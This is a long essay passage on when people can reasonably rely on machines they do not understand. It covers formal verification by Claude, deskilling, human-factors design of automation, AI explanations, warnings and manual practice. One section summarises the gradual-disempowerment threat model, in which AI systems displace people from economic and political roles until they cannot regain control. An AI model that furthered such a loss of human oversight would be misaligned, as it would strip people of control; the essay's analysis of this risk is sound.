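### Proofs that nobody has read

A mathematical proof can rule out failures that testing would miss. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification firm, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report on the project, says that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where other programs call a library. The proofs show that the code will not crash under stated conditions. The work also exposed faults that ordinary tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory.

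A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. A proof checker compares every step with a fixed set of logical rules and rejects any step that breaks them. It should reject a bad proof whoever wrote it, so it doesn't matter how opaque the AI is. People who rely on the result need to trust the checker and understand what the theorem states, but they don't have to read the proof.

Mathematicians now rely on such proofs too. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich accepted that the computer checked the proof far more strictly than he would. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), he asked himself whether he understood the proof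 and answered, "Not yet." Two outside organisations reviewed the code and were confident that it was correct, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians had understood a proof since the 1990s, so the computer check added assurance to what they already understood. They now have that assurance for the Riemann hypothesis too, but still have to work towards understanding it.

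Proofs about how software behaves are the best counterexample to the premise that people cannot predict what a system will do unless they understand it. Suppose a proof shows that a factory robot's software always cuts power to the motor within a tenth of a second of receiving a stop signal. A worker can then predict what the stop button will do, even in situations nobody has tested, without knowing how the rest of the software works.

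But a proof covers only what its theorem states. The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to single-threaded programs for one type of processor, running in a model of the Linux operating system. A library that cannot crash might still decode a picture wrongly. If someone cuts the wire from the robot's stop button, the arm keeps moving when someone presses the button, even though the theorem about the software is still true.

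People can also state the wrong theorem. The software company Succinct used Claude to verify the mathematics in one of its papers. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a mistake in the part that the checker accepts without proof made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim. The company found most of the problems only after building a tool to audit the work. Somebody therefore has to understand the few lines that state the theorem and know whether they match the real machine, even if nobody understands the millions of lines of proof.

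### Whether control is worth keeping for its own sake

The third premise depends on what "performs better" means. Automation often improves routine results but leaves people worse at coping when it fails, so it can be worth keeping them in control as insurance. But if a machine's record is better than people's even when it includes the accidents that follow the machine's failures, insurance is no longer a good reason to keep people in control, and control must be valuable in some other way to be worth keeping.

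Matthew Crawford values skilled driving for the kind of people it produces. His book *Why We Drive*, as described in The New Atlantis' *The End of History and the Fast Man*, argues that such driving is a form of self-government. Drivers have to follow unwritten rules as well as written ones, judge what strangers will do and restrain themselves. One of his examples is a 250-mile desert race in Nevada, where drivers keep to a strict speed limit near a local community although only their honour enforces it. Crawford thinks virtues, like skills, waste away without exercise. People need confidence in their own understanding to overrule an automatic system, and those who never acquire it develop a "habit of deference" that carries over into politics.

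Crawford (2023) does not object to all technology. He says that whether a tool empowers people or makes them dependent has a lot to do with how intelligible it is. He asks whether someone can look at a thing and at least imagine how it works, and whether it invites them to intervene.

The most serious difficulty with Crawford's argument is that drivers also put other people at risk. He says that humans are "actually pretty good at driving", but if driverless cars killed far fewer people, pedestrians could fairly ask why they should bear the extra risk for the good of drivers' character. Driving on a racetrack would preserve the skill, but not the give-and-take with strangers that he values.

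Crawford's political claim is also hard to establish. The New Atlantis supports it by citing the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who describes Swedes as deferring to officials and experts. But Swedes also drive, so driving evidently doesn't prevent deference. Daramus (2021), in *Book Review*, admires Crawford's work but says that many readers will find his picture of driving romantic, and criticises him for neglecting the environmental damage driving causes.

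Crawford concedes that he would sometimes want a driverless car. This suggests that he cares more about having the option to drive than about driving every time. He fears that people will lose that option, because lawmakers may ban human drivers or insurers may make driving too expensive.

Stuart Russell worries that people may stop learning skills if machines do all the necessary work. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he estimates that humans have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because they had to. Without that need, he thinks the culture that rewards learning might decay very quickly. Russell calls this enfeeblement and ranks it as a disaster alongside nuclear war and climate change.

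Russell cites E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a Machine looks after everyone and people fill their days with lectures. Those who tend the Machine know more and more about their own duties and less about their neighbours', until nobody understands the whole. Then the apparatus that carries out repairs breaks down, and nobody can mend it. The story helps to separate two losses, though it is not evidence that this will happen. People lose their purpose long before the Machine fails, which would trouble Russell even if it ran for ever. They also lose the ability to repair it, which harms them only when it stops.

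People still learn to do things that machines do better. Millions play chess, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. But people choose hobbies they enjoy, and few would learn to run a sewage works as a hobby. Hobbies might therefore preserve a sense of purpose but not the skills a society would need in an emergency.

Another reply to Crawford and Russell is that people can stop carrying out tasks and still decide how machines should do them. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* gives the example of software that removes posts from a website while people write its rules and review difficult cases. The essay then raises the worry that people learn to judge by making judgements and seeing the results, and may lose that ability if a machine makes the decisions.

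Writing a rule is an intervention, so the first premise applies to it too. Someone who has never handled complaints might ban posts containing threats without foreseeing that the software will also remove posts from victims who quote the threats they received. Rule-makers keep control only if they see enough individual cases to predict what their rules will do.

### A passenger, a shipowner and a society

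An airline passenger knows almost nothing about the aircraft and can't steer it. But she chose the flight, and could have taken a train or stayed at home. The crew can fly the plane, engineers understand how it works, and investigators who don't work for the airline examine accidents.

A shipowner who cannot navigate has more control than a passenger. He decides where the ship goes and hires a master to take it there, but he cannot tell whether a delay was due to bad weather or bad seamanship. In Plato's *Republic*, sailors who have never learned navigation try to persuade such an owner to give them the helm. An owner can ask a second master for an opinion, but it must be independent of the first master's. The alarm on the Royal Majesty lacked that independence.

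Now imagine a society in which machines navigate every ship and nobody remembers how. Its ships may be safer than any before them.

| | Airline passenger | Shipowner | Society without navigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Millions of flights | The master's earlier voyages | The machines' earlier voyages |
| Independent check | Regulators and accident investigators | A second master | Only other machines |
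| Way out | Before boarding | Replace the master | Stop sailing |
| Someone who understands | Crew and engineers | The master | Nobody |

The passenger and the shipowner can rely on other people's knowledge, but this society has nobody left to ask. It could try to relearn navigation from old books or from the machines. That would take time, though, and lessons from a machine would be a poor basis for checking that machine for errors.

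### How sensible choices can add up to a loss

A society could get into this position without anyone making a foolish decision. Suppose 1,000 shipping firms use the same navigation system, and each employs a human navigator for £60,000 a year. Every year there is a 1% chance of a fault that would stop all the ships and cost each firm £1 million unless the industry still has at least 50 navigators to deal with it.

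A firm that dismisses its navigator saves £60,000 and loses nothing as long as plenty of other navigators remain. Even if its navigator were the last of the 50, its own expected loss would be only £10,000 a year (1% of £1 million). So every firm has a reason to dismiss its navigator. If they all do, the industry's expected loss is £10 million a year, although 50 navigators would cost only £3 million.

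*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues much more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI gradually takes over these roles, people lose influence even when every AI system does what its owner asked. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes machines more likely to take them over. In the more extreme versions of the scenario, markets move too fast for people to take part, and citizens need AI to understand the laws they live under.

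Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might be unable to stop their loss of influence even if they noticed it, because the pressures behind it reinforce each other. For example, a government might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use their growing wealth to influence both the government and public opinion. This argument is based on incentives and does not measure how much influence people have lost so far.

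In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people have often resisted new technologies or changed their course. There are already small examples of this. Crawford describes people in San Francisco who put traffic cones on driverless cars to disable them.

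The objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but opposition can succeed only if people have something to replace the machine. Protesters can stop a driverless car with a traffic cone, and its passengers can still walk or find a human driver. Protesters who stopped every ship in a society without navigators would also stop its food imports. Jedlička's own list of neglected social forces includes lock-in, which makes earlier choices hard to reverse and would contribute to the decline.

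*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation alone does not disempower anyone. People who delegate may still have the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The 1,000 shipping firms, for example, could solve their problem by each paying a £3,000 levy to employ 50 navigators, but they would have to agree on it while there were still navigators to employ.

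### Four conditions for relying on a machine

Being a passenger is not always unreasonable, but the arguments in its defence depend on safeguards that are sometimes missing. It is reasonable to rely on a machine one doesn't understand when the machine has a good track record, someone can check it independently, its users can stop relying on it, and somebody does understand it. These conditions apply more strictly the more harm a failure would do, so a program that recommends films needs little more than a decent record.

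A track record justifies relying on a machine only if it comes from the current version, used in similar conditions, and is long enough to detect the harm in question. Where failures would be rare but disastrous, a proof or a well-understood physical limit may be better evidence than years of success.

An independent check must not fail whenever the machine does. A second program that uses the same data may not be independent, and a reviewer who approves whatever the machine recommends is not. The person checking must also be free to report a fault, and must not profit from overlooking one, which the Post Office did.

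A way out has to work in the time available. An airline passenger can back out only before boarding, which is enough because others can deal with emergencies in the air. A hospital that can switch off its scanning tool has a way out only if its radiologists can read all the scans without it. If they can't, switching it off endangers patients by leaving scans unread.

Nobody can explain every output of a large learned system, so the requirement that someone understand it has to be relaxed. A more realistic requirement is a person who knows what the tests or proofs cover, can recognise when the system is outside those limits, and has the authority to withdraw it. This is less understanding than Koskinen thinks science requires, so the other three conditions for relying on the system have to be stronger to compensate.

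Individual users can meet all four conditions and still help to undermine them. When the first shipping firm dismissed its navigator, the system had a good record, and 999 other navigators could check it, take over from it and explain it. The second firm was in almost the same position. No single firm would notice when there were too few navigators, so someone has to count them across the whole industry.

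## Designing machines that people can read and predict

People can sensibly rely on a machine only if somebody understands it, and designers can make it much easier or harder to understand. Many of the principles they can follow date from the 1980s and early 1990s, when researchers were trying to explain why crews misunderstood automated aircraft and power plants.

### Silent autopilots and talkative co-pilots

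The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that people were blaming automation for problems caused by a lack of feedback. He imagined a captain who hands control either to the autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. The captain is no longer flying in either case, but the feedback differs if an engine slowly loses power. The autopilot silently turns the control wheel further and further, as it did on the China Airlines 747, whereas a first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more."

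Norman supports this with a report from a three-engined airliner. The flight engineer noticed that one fuel tank was emptying although all the engines were drawing from another. He did not know why, but he mentioned it, and the captain sent him to look at the wing. Meanwhile the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had turned the wheel to correct for the imbalance. Either pilot could have noticed this earlier, but the cue was subtle. When Norman took part in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the report.

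Feedback can also fail without automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after the first officer warned the captain that they were too low and received no reply. The captain was incapacitated and may already have died of a heart attack. But he was the airline's president, had just hired the first officer, often flew low and hardly ever answered such calls. The first officer therefore could not tell from the captain's silence that anything was wrong, much as the operators at Three Mile Island could not tell from the indicator light whether the relief valve had closed.

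The Cape Cod crash shows that poor feedback is dangerous in itself, but it doesn't show that better feedback would solve the problems of automation. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the people who only watched the machine had the basic facts but still understood the situation less well. In a later essay that discusses automated cars, Norman himself stresses complacency and recalls arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there".

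Designers often leave feedback out because the machine works without it. An autopilot designer's task is finished when the aircraft flies level. Good feedback is also hard to design. Any competent programmer could make an autopilot report that it was turning the wheel unusually far, but the next fault would involve a different system. If every instrument has its own alarm, the crew gets too many alarms. Norman wanted feedback closer to the conversation of a good crew, and admitted that nobody knew how to build it. AI agents can now describe their own work in fluent sentences, but this is not enough. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment got a summary of what their agent had done and still understood their code less well.

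### Information and predictability

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Charles Billings (1991) of NASA derived his requirements from the pilot's responsibility for the flight. Pilots can command an aircraft only if they are involved in flying or managing it, and they can stay involved only if they know what is happening. They therefore need continuous information about the flight's state and progress, though they do not need to see everything. Billings notes that automation had relieved pilots of much of the continuous work of control but had given them more to keep track of.

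He also required automation to be predictable. Computers can fail at any time and in unexpected ways, so pilots have to monitor them by comparing what the aircraft does with what it normally does. If its normal behaviour often surprises them, they are unlikely to recognise a fault. Airlines could test predictability by pausing a simulator at random moments during normal operation and asking the crew what the aircraft will do next.

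Helpful automation can be harder to predict. Billings describes the MD-11, an airliner that in some phases of flight tried to infer what its pilots intended and adjusted the aircraft and engines to match. This saves work when the guess is correct, but after a wrong guess the pilots have to find out what the computer assumed. Another of his principles is that people and machines that monitor each other must each know what the other is trying to do, so a machine that acts on a guess about the pilot's intentions should display that guess.

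### Decisions a person can retrace

Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously, and she wanted controllers that compensate for faults to detect unusual changes too. In the earlier leaking-tank example, an alarm could go off when the valve was supplying 80 litres a minute instead of the usual 60. The operator would learn of the leak after 20 minutes instead of more than 40, while the valve still had half its spare capacity. Engineers can test a design by introducing faults in a simulator and measuring how much time operators have left to respond when they notice.

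She also argued that when a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and criteria, and at a pace, that the person can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot go back through the steps to see how far they agree.

A waterworks might have to choose between two pump controllers. The simple one starts the second pump when the reservoir is less than 40% full and stops it at 80%. The other searches through millions of schedules and saves £20,000 a year in electricity. If the second pump starts when the reservoir is 55% full, an operator with the simple controller knows that something is wrong. With the other controller, the early start might be a fault or a response to tomorrow's electricity prices. If a missed fault would cost £1 million, the simple controller is worth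 the extra electricity as long as it reduces the chance of missing one by more than two percentage points a year.

Some decisions have to be made faster than anyone can follow. Bainbridge accepted this for failures that develop within seconds, which need a reliable automatic response. She thought nobody should build a plant if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. Large learned systems can be hard to follow for a reason other than speed. Even experts may be unable to retrace how one reached a particular output, so whoever supervises it needs another way to judge what it does.

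### Showing the physics instead of the gauges

Designers can show the process itself clearly enough for an operator to judge what any controller is doing to it. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) sets out principles for such displays, mainly for industrial plants. Control room designers usually listed possible accidents and worked out which readings an operator would need in each. Vicente and Rasmussen pointed out that this method cannot cover events nobody foresaw, which they considered the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large plants.

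They started instead from the physical and other constraints on a plant. When the plant works properly, certain relationships hold between its measurements. For example, water that flows into a tank must either flow out again or raise the level. A fault breaks at least one of these relationships, whether or not anyone foresaw the fault. An operator can be sure of seeing the break only if the display includes every quantity in the relationship. Nobody knows in advance which relationship will break, so the display has to cover every one that matters to the plant's goals.

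Conventional control rooms had one dial for each sensor. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) illustrate this by imagining someone who ties a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms. The person cannot see the shoe and relies on 15 dials, which give the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. The dials contain a lot of information, but it would be very hard to tell from them that a lace had snapped.

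An ecological display is meant to let operators see the state of a plant directly. It links descriptions of the plant at several levels, from its purpose to its flows of mass and energy to individual pumps and valves. An operator who sees that a goal is at risk can then trace it down to the parts that serve it. Each visual cue should also correspond to one condition of the process. The pressuriser water level indicator at Three Mile Island did not meet this requirement, because a high reading could mean either plenty of water or a system full of steam.

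### A tank with a hidden fault

Vicente and Rasmussen applied these principles to DURESS, a simulated plant with two reservoirs. The operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting the demand for water from each.

Suppose the warmer reservoir holds 600 litres. Every minute 12 litres of water at 10°C flow in and 12 litres flow out, and the heater supplies enough heat to warm 12 litres by 30 degrees, or 360 litre-degrees. Two balances then apply:

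- change in volume per minute = inflow − outflow
- change in temperature per minute = (inflow × (10 − temperature) + heat) / volume

In normal operation both changes are zero, since 12 − 12 = 0 and (12 × (10 − 40) + 360) / 600 = 0. The table shows what happens at first when something goes wrong. In every row, the meters show 12 litres a minute in and 12 out.

| What has happened | Volume | Temperature | Balance that seems to fail |
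|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Steady | Steady | Neither |
| The reservoir leaks 3 litres a minute | Falls by 3 litres a minute | Steady | Volume |
| The heater gives 20% less heat than its setting | Steady | Falls by 0.12°C a minute | Temperature |
| The inflow drops to 9 litres a minute, but its meter sticks at 12 | Falls by 3 litres a minute | Rises by 0.15°C a minute | Both |

In the last row, both balances seem to fail, which suggests that the inflow meter is at fault, because both balances include the inflow. An operator could work this out without having seen or heard of a stuck meter.

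A conventional panel could display the same readings, but the operator would have to remember the balances and do the arithmetic. An ecological display shows the balances visually. For example, it could show the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. When the bars are equally long, the line is vertical and the water level should stay constant. If the level sinks while the line is vertical, some water is unaccounted for. A similar drawing can show whether the temperature should be changing.

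Even so, the display cannot identify every fault. A leak looks the same as an outflow meter that reads three litres too low. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that designers can show only the constraints they know about, that sensor readings are noisy, and that some quantities cannot be measured. Something the designer left out can also become important when a fault occurs. If a shoelace broke, for instance, it would help to know the tension in the lace, but their imaginary panel has no dial for it.

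### Comparisons with ordinary displays

*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, which reports the original DURESS experiment, found no earlier comparison between this kind of display and another type. One of the experiment's two displays showed only the component settings and the quantities the operator had to control, while the other also showed the flows and balances. Vicente and Rasmussen described the results as preliminary support for their approach.

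In 1996 Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente reported on a small group of people who operated a version of DURESS for about an hour every weekday for six months. In normal operation, most of them did about equally well whichever display they had. But those with the conventional display were less consistent and occasionally took twice as long as usual, even after more than five months of practice.

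The ecological display in these experiments contained more information than the conventional one, so its benefit may have come from the extra information rather than the arrangement. Catherine Burns addressed this in 2000 by varying how closely a display brought related items together. People noticed faults fastest with a display that combined the items only a little, but they diagnosed faults fastest and most accurately with the display that combined the items most. The arrangement therefore seems to matter, though more for understanding a fault than for noticing it.

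People might also trust a persuasive display even when its data are wrong. In 2004 Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson found that people diagnosed failures best with an ecological display, as long as the plant had enough sensors to support it.

Ecological displays can also help people judge a computer's advice. In a Dutch simulation of air traffic control, 16 people, none of them professional controllers, supervised a computer that suggested how to keep aircraft apart. All of them could see danger zones showing which speeds and headings would lead to a conflict, and half could also click on a zone to see which aircraft caused it. Sometimes an aircraft reported the wrong position, which made the advice wrong too. In complex traffic, people with the clickable display identified the faulty aircraft significantly more often. They did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, but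 this is hard to interpret because participants often accepted advice just to get manual control of the aircraft.

### Working with a robot

A display tells people about a machine but does not necessarily let them change what it does. In 2014 Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues described coactive design, a method for building robots that work closely with people. The designer breaks a job into steps and asks who could do each one and how the other could help. The answers determine what the person and the robot need from each other:

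- **Observability:** each can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task and surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each acts predictably enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does.

A walking robot might show its operator where it plans to put its feet and let the operator move those points before it takes a step. The operator can then predict the robot's path and correct it. If the operator could see the planned footsteps but only press an emergency stop, they could see a mistake coming and halt the robot, but they couldn't steer it around the mistake.

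The three requirements correspond to a current picture, a mental model and the authority to act. They cover less fully whether the person has the skill and time to use that authority. Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 contest with simulated robots, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and came first. The win shows that the method is workable, but it is weak evidence of how much the method contributed, because the teams also differed in many other ways.

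### Explanations that persuade

Many developers hope explanations can make learned systems easier to oversee. For example, an AI system might highlight the words that most affected its judgement of a text, or give its reasons in sentences.

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together could do better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

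Language models have a similar effect. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people used a language model to answer factual questions. They relied more on its answers, right or wrong, when it explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Shaw and Nave's chatbot also explained its wrong answers, but they didn't test a version without explanations, so their experiment doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to cognitive surrender.

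Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, review other studies and conclude that popular types of explanation bring users little or no benefit. People given such explanations are no better at rejecting wrong outputs or accepting right ones. Buijsman and colleagues add that explanations don't help people anticipate what a system will do in new cases.

In the 2021 experiments they cite for that last claim, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. People who could see the workings of a model with only a few inputs did get better at predicting its outputs. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. So making a machine more predictable does not guarantee that people will catch its errors.

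### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it helps people verify the answer, and that most explanations don't help them do this. Suppose an AI tool reports that an 80-page contract ends on 31 March. If it explains that it considered the renewal terms and notice periods, the reader still has to search the contract to check the date, but if it points to the clause that contains the date, the reader can check it in a minute. This could be why sources helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment when explanations alone did not.

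In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI that suggested the exit. When a maze was hard and an explanation made the answer much easier to check, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. A marked route makes the answer easy to check because anyone can follow it and see whether it goes through a wall.

Explanations of this kind help much less when the machine has missed something. If the CT tool highlights a region as bleeding, the radiologist can look there and decide. But if it finds no bleeding, it has no region to highlight, and she has to read the whole scan to check. Similarly, the clause with the end date does not show whether another clause overrides it.

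Developers can test an explanation by measuring how long people take to check an answer, and how many wrong answers they catch, with and without it. Asking users whether the explanation is clear or makes them trust the system more is a poor substitute, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer would also score well.

### Signs that an AI system may be failing

Buijsman and colleagues suggest looking beyond explanations for now and giving users signs that a particular output may be unreliable. They argue that using a tool well includes knowing when to stop relying on it and examine it. A damaged shovel, for example, looks and feels wrong, and radiologists pause an MRI scan if the patient breathes at the wrong moment because they know the image will be inaccurate. Most AI systems don't give users such signs, since their wrong outputs look just like their right ones.

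Buijsman and colleagues propose a warning that would appear when an input is very different from the system's training data, because AI systems tend to be less reliable on such inputs. Another warning would draw attention to evidence that the system ignores. Their example is NarxCare, which uses records of medicine purchases to predict whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted. The records can include painkillers bought for a pet. A second program could point out prescriptions from vets, so that the doctor knows there may be an innocent explanation. The doctor must also be free to act on this information, but according to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk losing their licence.

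They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such warnings improve decisions. A warning about unusual inputs would also miss errors on ordinary-looking ones. For example, a system that has learned to recognise bananas partly by their colour may mistake another bright yellow object for one. A system's confidence is not a reliable guide either, because small changes to an image can make the system give a wildly wrong answer with high confidence.

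An imperfect warning can still be useful. Suppose a scanning tool misreads 50 of 1,000 scans, and a warning appears on 40 of those and on 95 of the 950 it reads correctly. A radiologist who carefully rereads the 135 flagged scans could find 40 errors, whereas rereading 135 scans at random would turn up only about seven.

People may take the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, as many students did in Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment. Suppose radiologists used to catch 25 of 50 errors by themselves, and now check only the scans that a warning system flags. They do better than before if the system flags 40 of the errors, but worse if it flags only 20. A hospital should therefore measure what share of real errors the system flags, and whether staff still check the unflagged scans.

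## Keeping people practised and able to intervene

A clear display or warning helps only if the person who sees it can still act on it. Organisations can leave people part of the work, make them practise, slow down their approvals, or give them the power to stop or overrule the machine. Each measure has a drawback, usually slower work, added expense or frustration, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

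### Leaving people part of the job

Designers can choose arrangements between manual work and full automation. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley compared ten ways of dividing a task. They split the task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and gave each part to a person, a computer or both. Thirty university students used these arrangements in a simulation where they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. In some trials the automation stopped three times, for a minute each, and the students had to carry on by hand.

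The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. This worked well whether they picked boxes one at a time or lined up several for the computer. But when the automation stopped, students who had been lining boxes up took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes. Kaber and Endsley think these students had been concentrating on future boxes and ignoring the present. Being busy and making every decision therefore doesn't guarantee that a person is prepared to take over.

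More human involvement was not always better. Students understood the situation best when they did not have to select the options alone, whereas Endsley and Kiris had found that people understood less when they stopped deciding. Kaber and Endsley suggest that selecting options took up time the students needed to watch the boxes. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people did worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. It may be better for a person to do one whole step alone than to share every step with the computer.

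This is weak evidence for choosing between arrangements. Each student did two trials with failures, so if the researchers spread these 60 trials evenly, each arrangement had only six.

### Taking a task back for ten minutes

Designers can also have tasks pass back and forth between person and machine, which researchers call adaptive automation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short spell of manual work would make people better at monitoring. In three 30-minute flight simulation sessions, participants tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while automation handled the engine gauges. They also had to notice when the automation failed, as it sometimes did.

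For the first 40 minutes, automation managed the gauges and everyone was poor at noticing when it failed. One group then managed the gauges by hand for ten minutes before the automation took over again. In a second group, only people who had been missing too many failures did this. A control group used the automation throughout. Both groups that included a manual period detected significantly more failures afterwards.

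The manual spell took a ninth of the total time. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the benefit would last for a whole shift. Giving manual work only to people who monitor badly spares everyone else the effort, but identifying them requires enough failures. If a plant's automation fails once a year, its managers would have to schedule manual work at fixed intervals.

The later paper *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013) also returned a monitoring task to people halfway through a simulation, but found no significant effect. Mouloua worked on both this study and the 1996 one. The later study divided its 60 participants between several groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even so, the 1996 result is not secure enough to support a rule about how often people should take over.

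*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation. On average, task performance improved by about 0.35 standard deviations, handling of errors and failures improved by about 0.30, and workload fell by about 0.50. These averages combine comparisons with fixed automation and with manual work, so part of the gain may come from having automation at all rather than from its being adaptive.

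None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long term. Of the two that had people do the task by hand afterwards, one found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation. A decline would not be surprising, because if a system takes over whenever the work gets hard, people practise only the easy parts.

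According to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013), regularly switching between automated and manual control is a problematic long-term strategy, because people lose something each time they take up, give up or resume manual control.

How much a handover disrupts people's understanding may depend on who decides when to switch. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on simulated flight tasks. In some sessions the automation needed the pilot's consent to take over a task, and in others it took over by itself. Pilots understood the situation much better across these handovers when their consent was required. Displays that showed the automation's state and reasons increased the pilots' workload and reduced their understanding, so Vogl and colleagues recommend showing this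 information selectively or on demand.

But people who have stopped paying attention may be the least likely to ask for more work, and the participants in the 1996 experiment did not choose when to take over. An employer could combine the two approaches by requiring a fixed amount of manual work in each shift and letting the operator choose when to do it.

### Practice at work and in simulators

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If an organisation found this idea laughable, she wrote, it would have to provide simulator practice instead. Operators may well welcome the chance to take manual control. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

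Practising manual control costs money when the machine does the job better. Suppose a plant wastes an extra £200 of material for every hour of manual control. Half an hour of practice in each of three daily shifts would cost £300 a day, or about £110,000 a year. That is worth paying if it reduces the yearly chance of a £10 million accident by more than about 1.1 percentage points. But nobody has measured how much such practice reduces the risk, so a manager has to guess.

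A simulator wastes no material and lets people practise emergencies. According to Bainbridge, even a very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. European aviation rules will soon make it easier to act on this distinction. From 30 April 2028, training organisations will be able to move suitable parts of the training for an aircraft type from full-flight simulators to other approved devices, according to AFM's *EASA's 2028 FSTD Rules Create New Course-Design Options for ATOs* (2026).

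No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about but the trainee may not. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. This fits Casner and colleagues' finding that pilots who had rehearsed instrument failures handled an unfamiliar one no better than those who had not. Bainbridge added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

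Aviation regulators require pilots to practise some manual flying and recommend more. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert to airlines, lists manual exercises that the FAA had recently added to compulsory training, including flying without reliable airspeed readings, preventing and recovering from stalls, and flying departures and arrivals on instruments. The Air France 447 co-pilots needed the first two at high altitude.

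The FAA encourages, but does not require, airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time on passenger flights, when conditions permit. It wants the captain to decide case by case, and advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is also not legally binding, adds that every pilot is responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand, and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities for practice.

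The FAA has good reason to avoid an arbitrary quota for practice, since the right amount is unknown. But without a quota, practice depends on airlines and pilots choosing to do it, and few of the pilots Casner and colleagues tested chose to practise.

European airlines have widely different policies on manual flying, according to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. Some require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA also recommends manual practice, but is more cautious than the FAA about extensive manual flying on normal flights. It wants airlines to use flight data to check whether flights are less precise than usual when pilots fly manually.

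EASA lists altitude among the factors to consider before flying by hand, and discourages it where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation, roughly 29,000 to 41,000 feet. Air France 447 was at 35,000 feet when its autopilot disconnected. Even pilots who often fly by hand near airports therefore need a simulator to practise for that emergency.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

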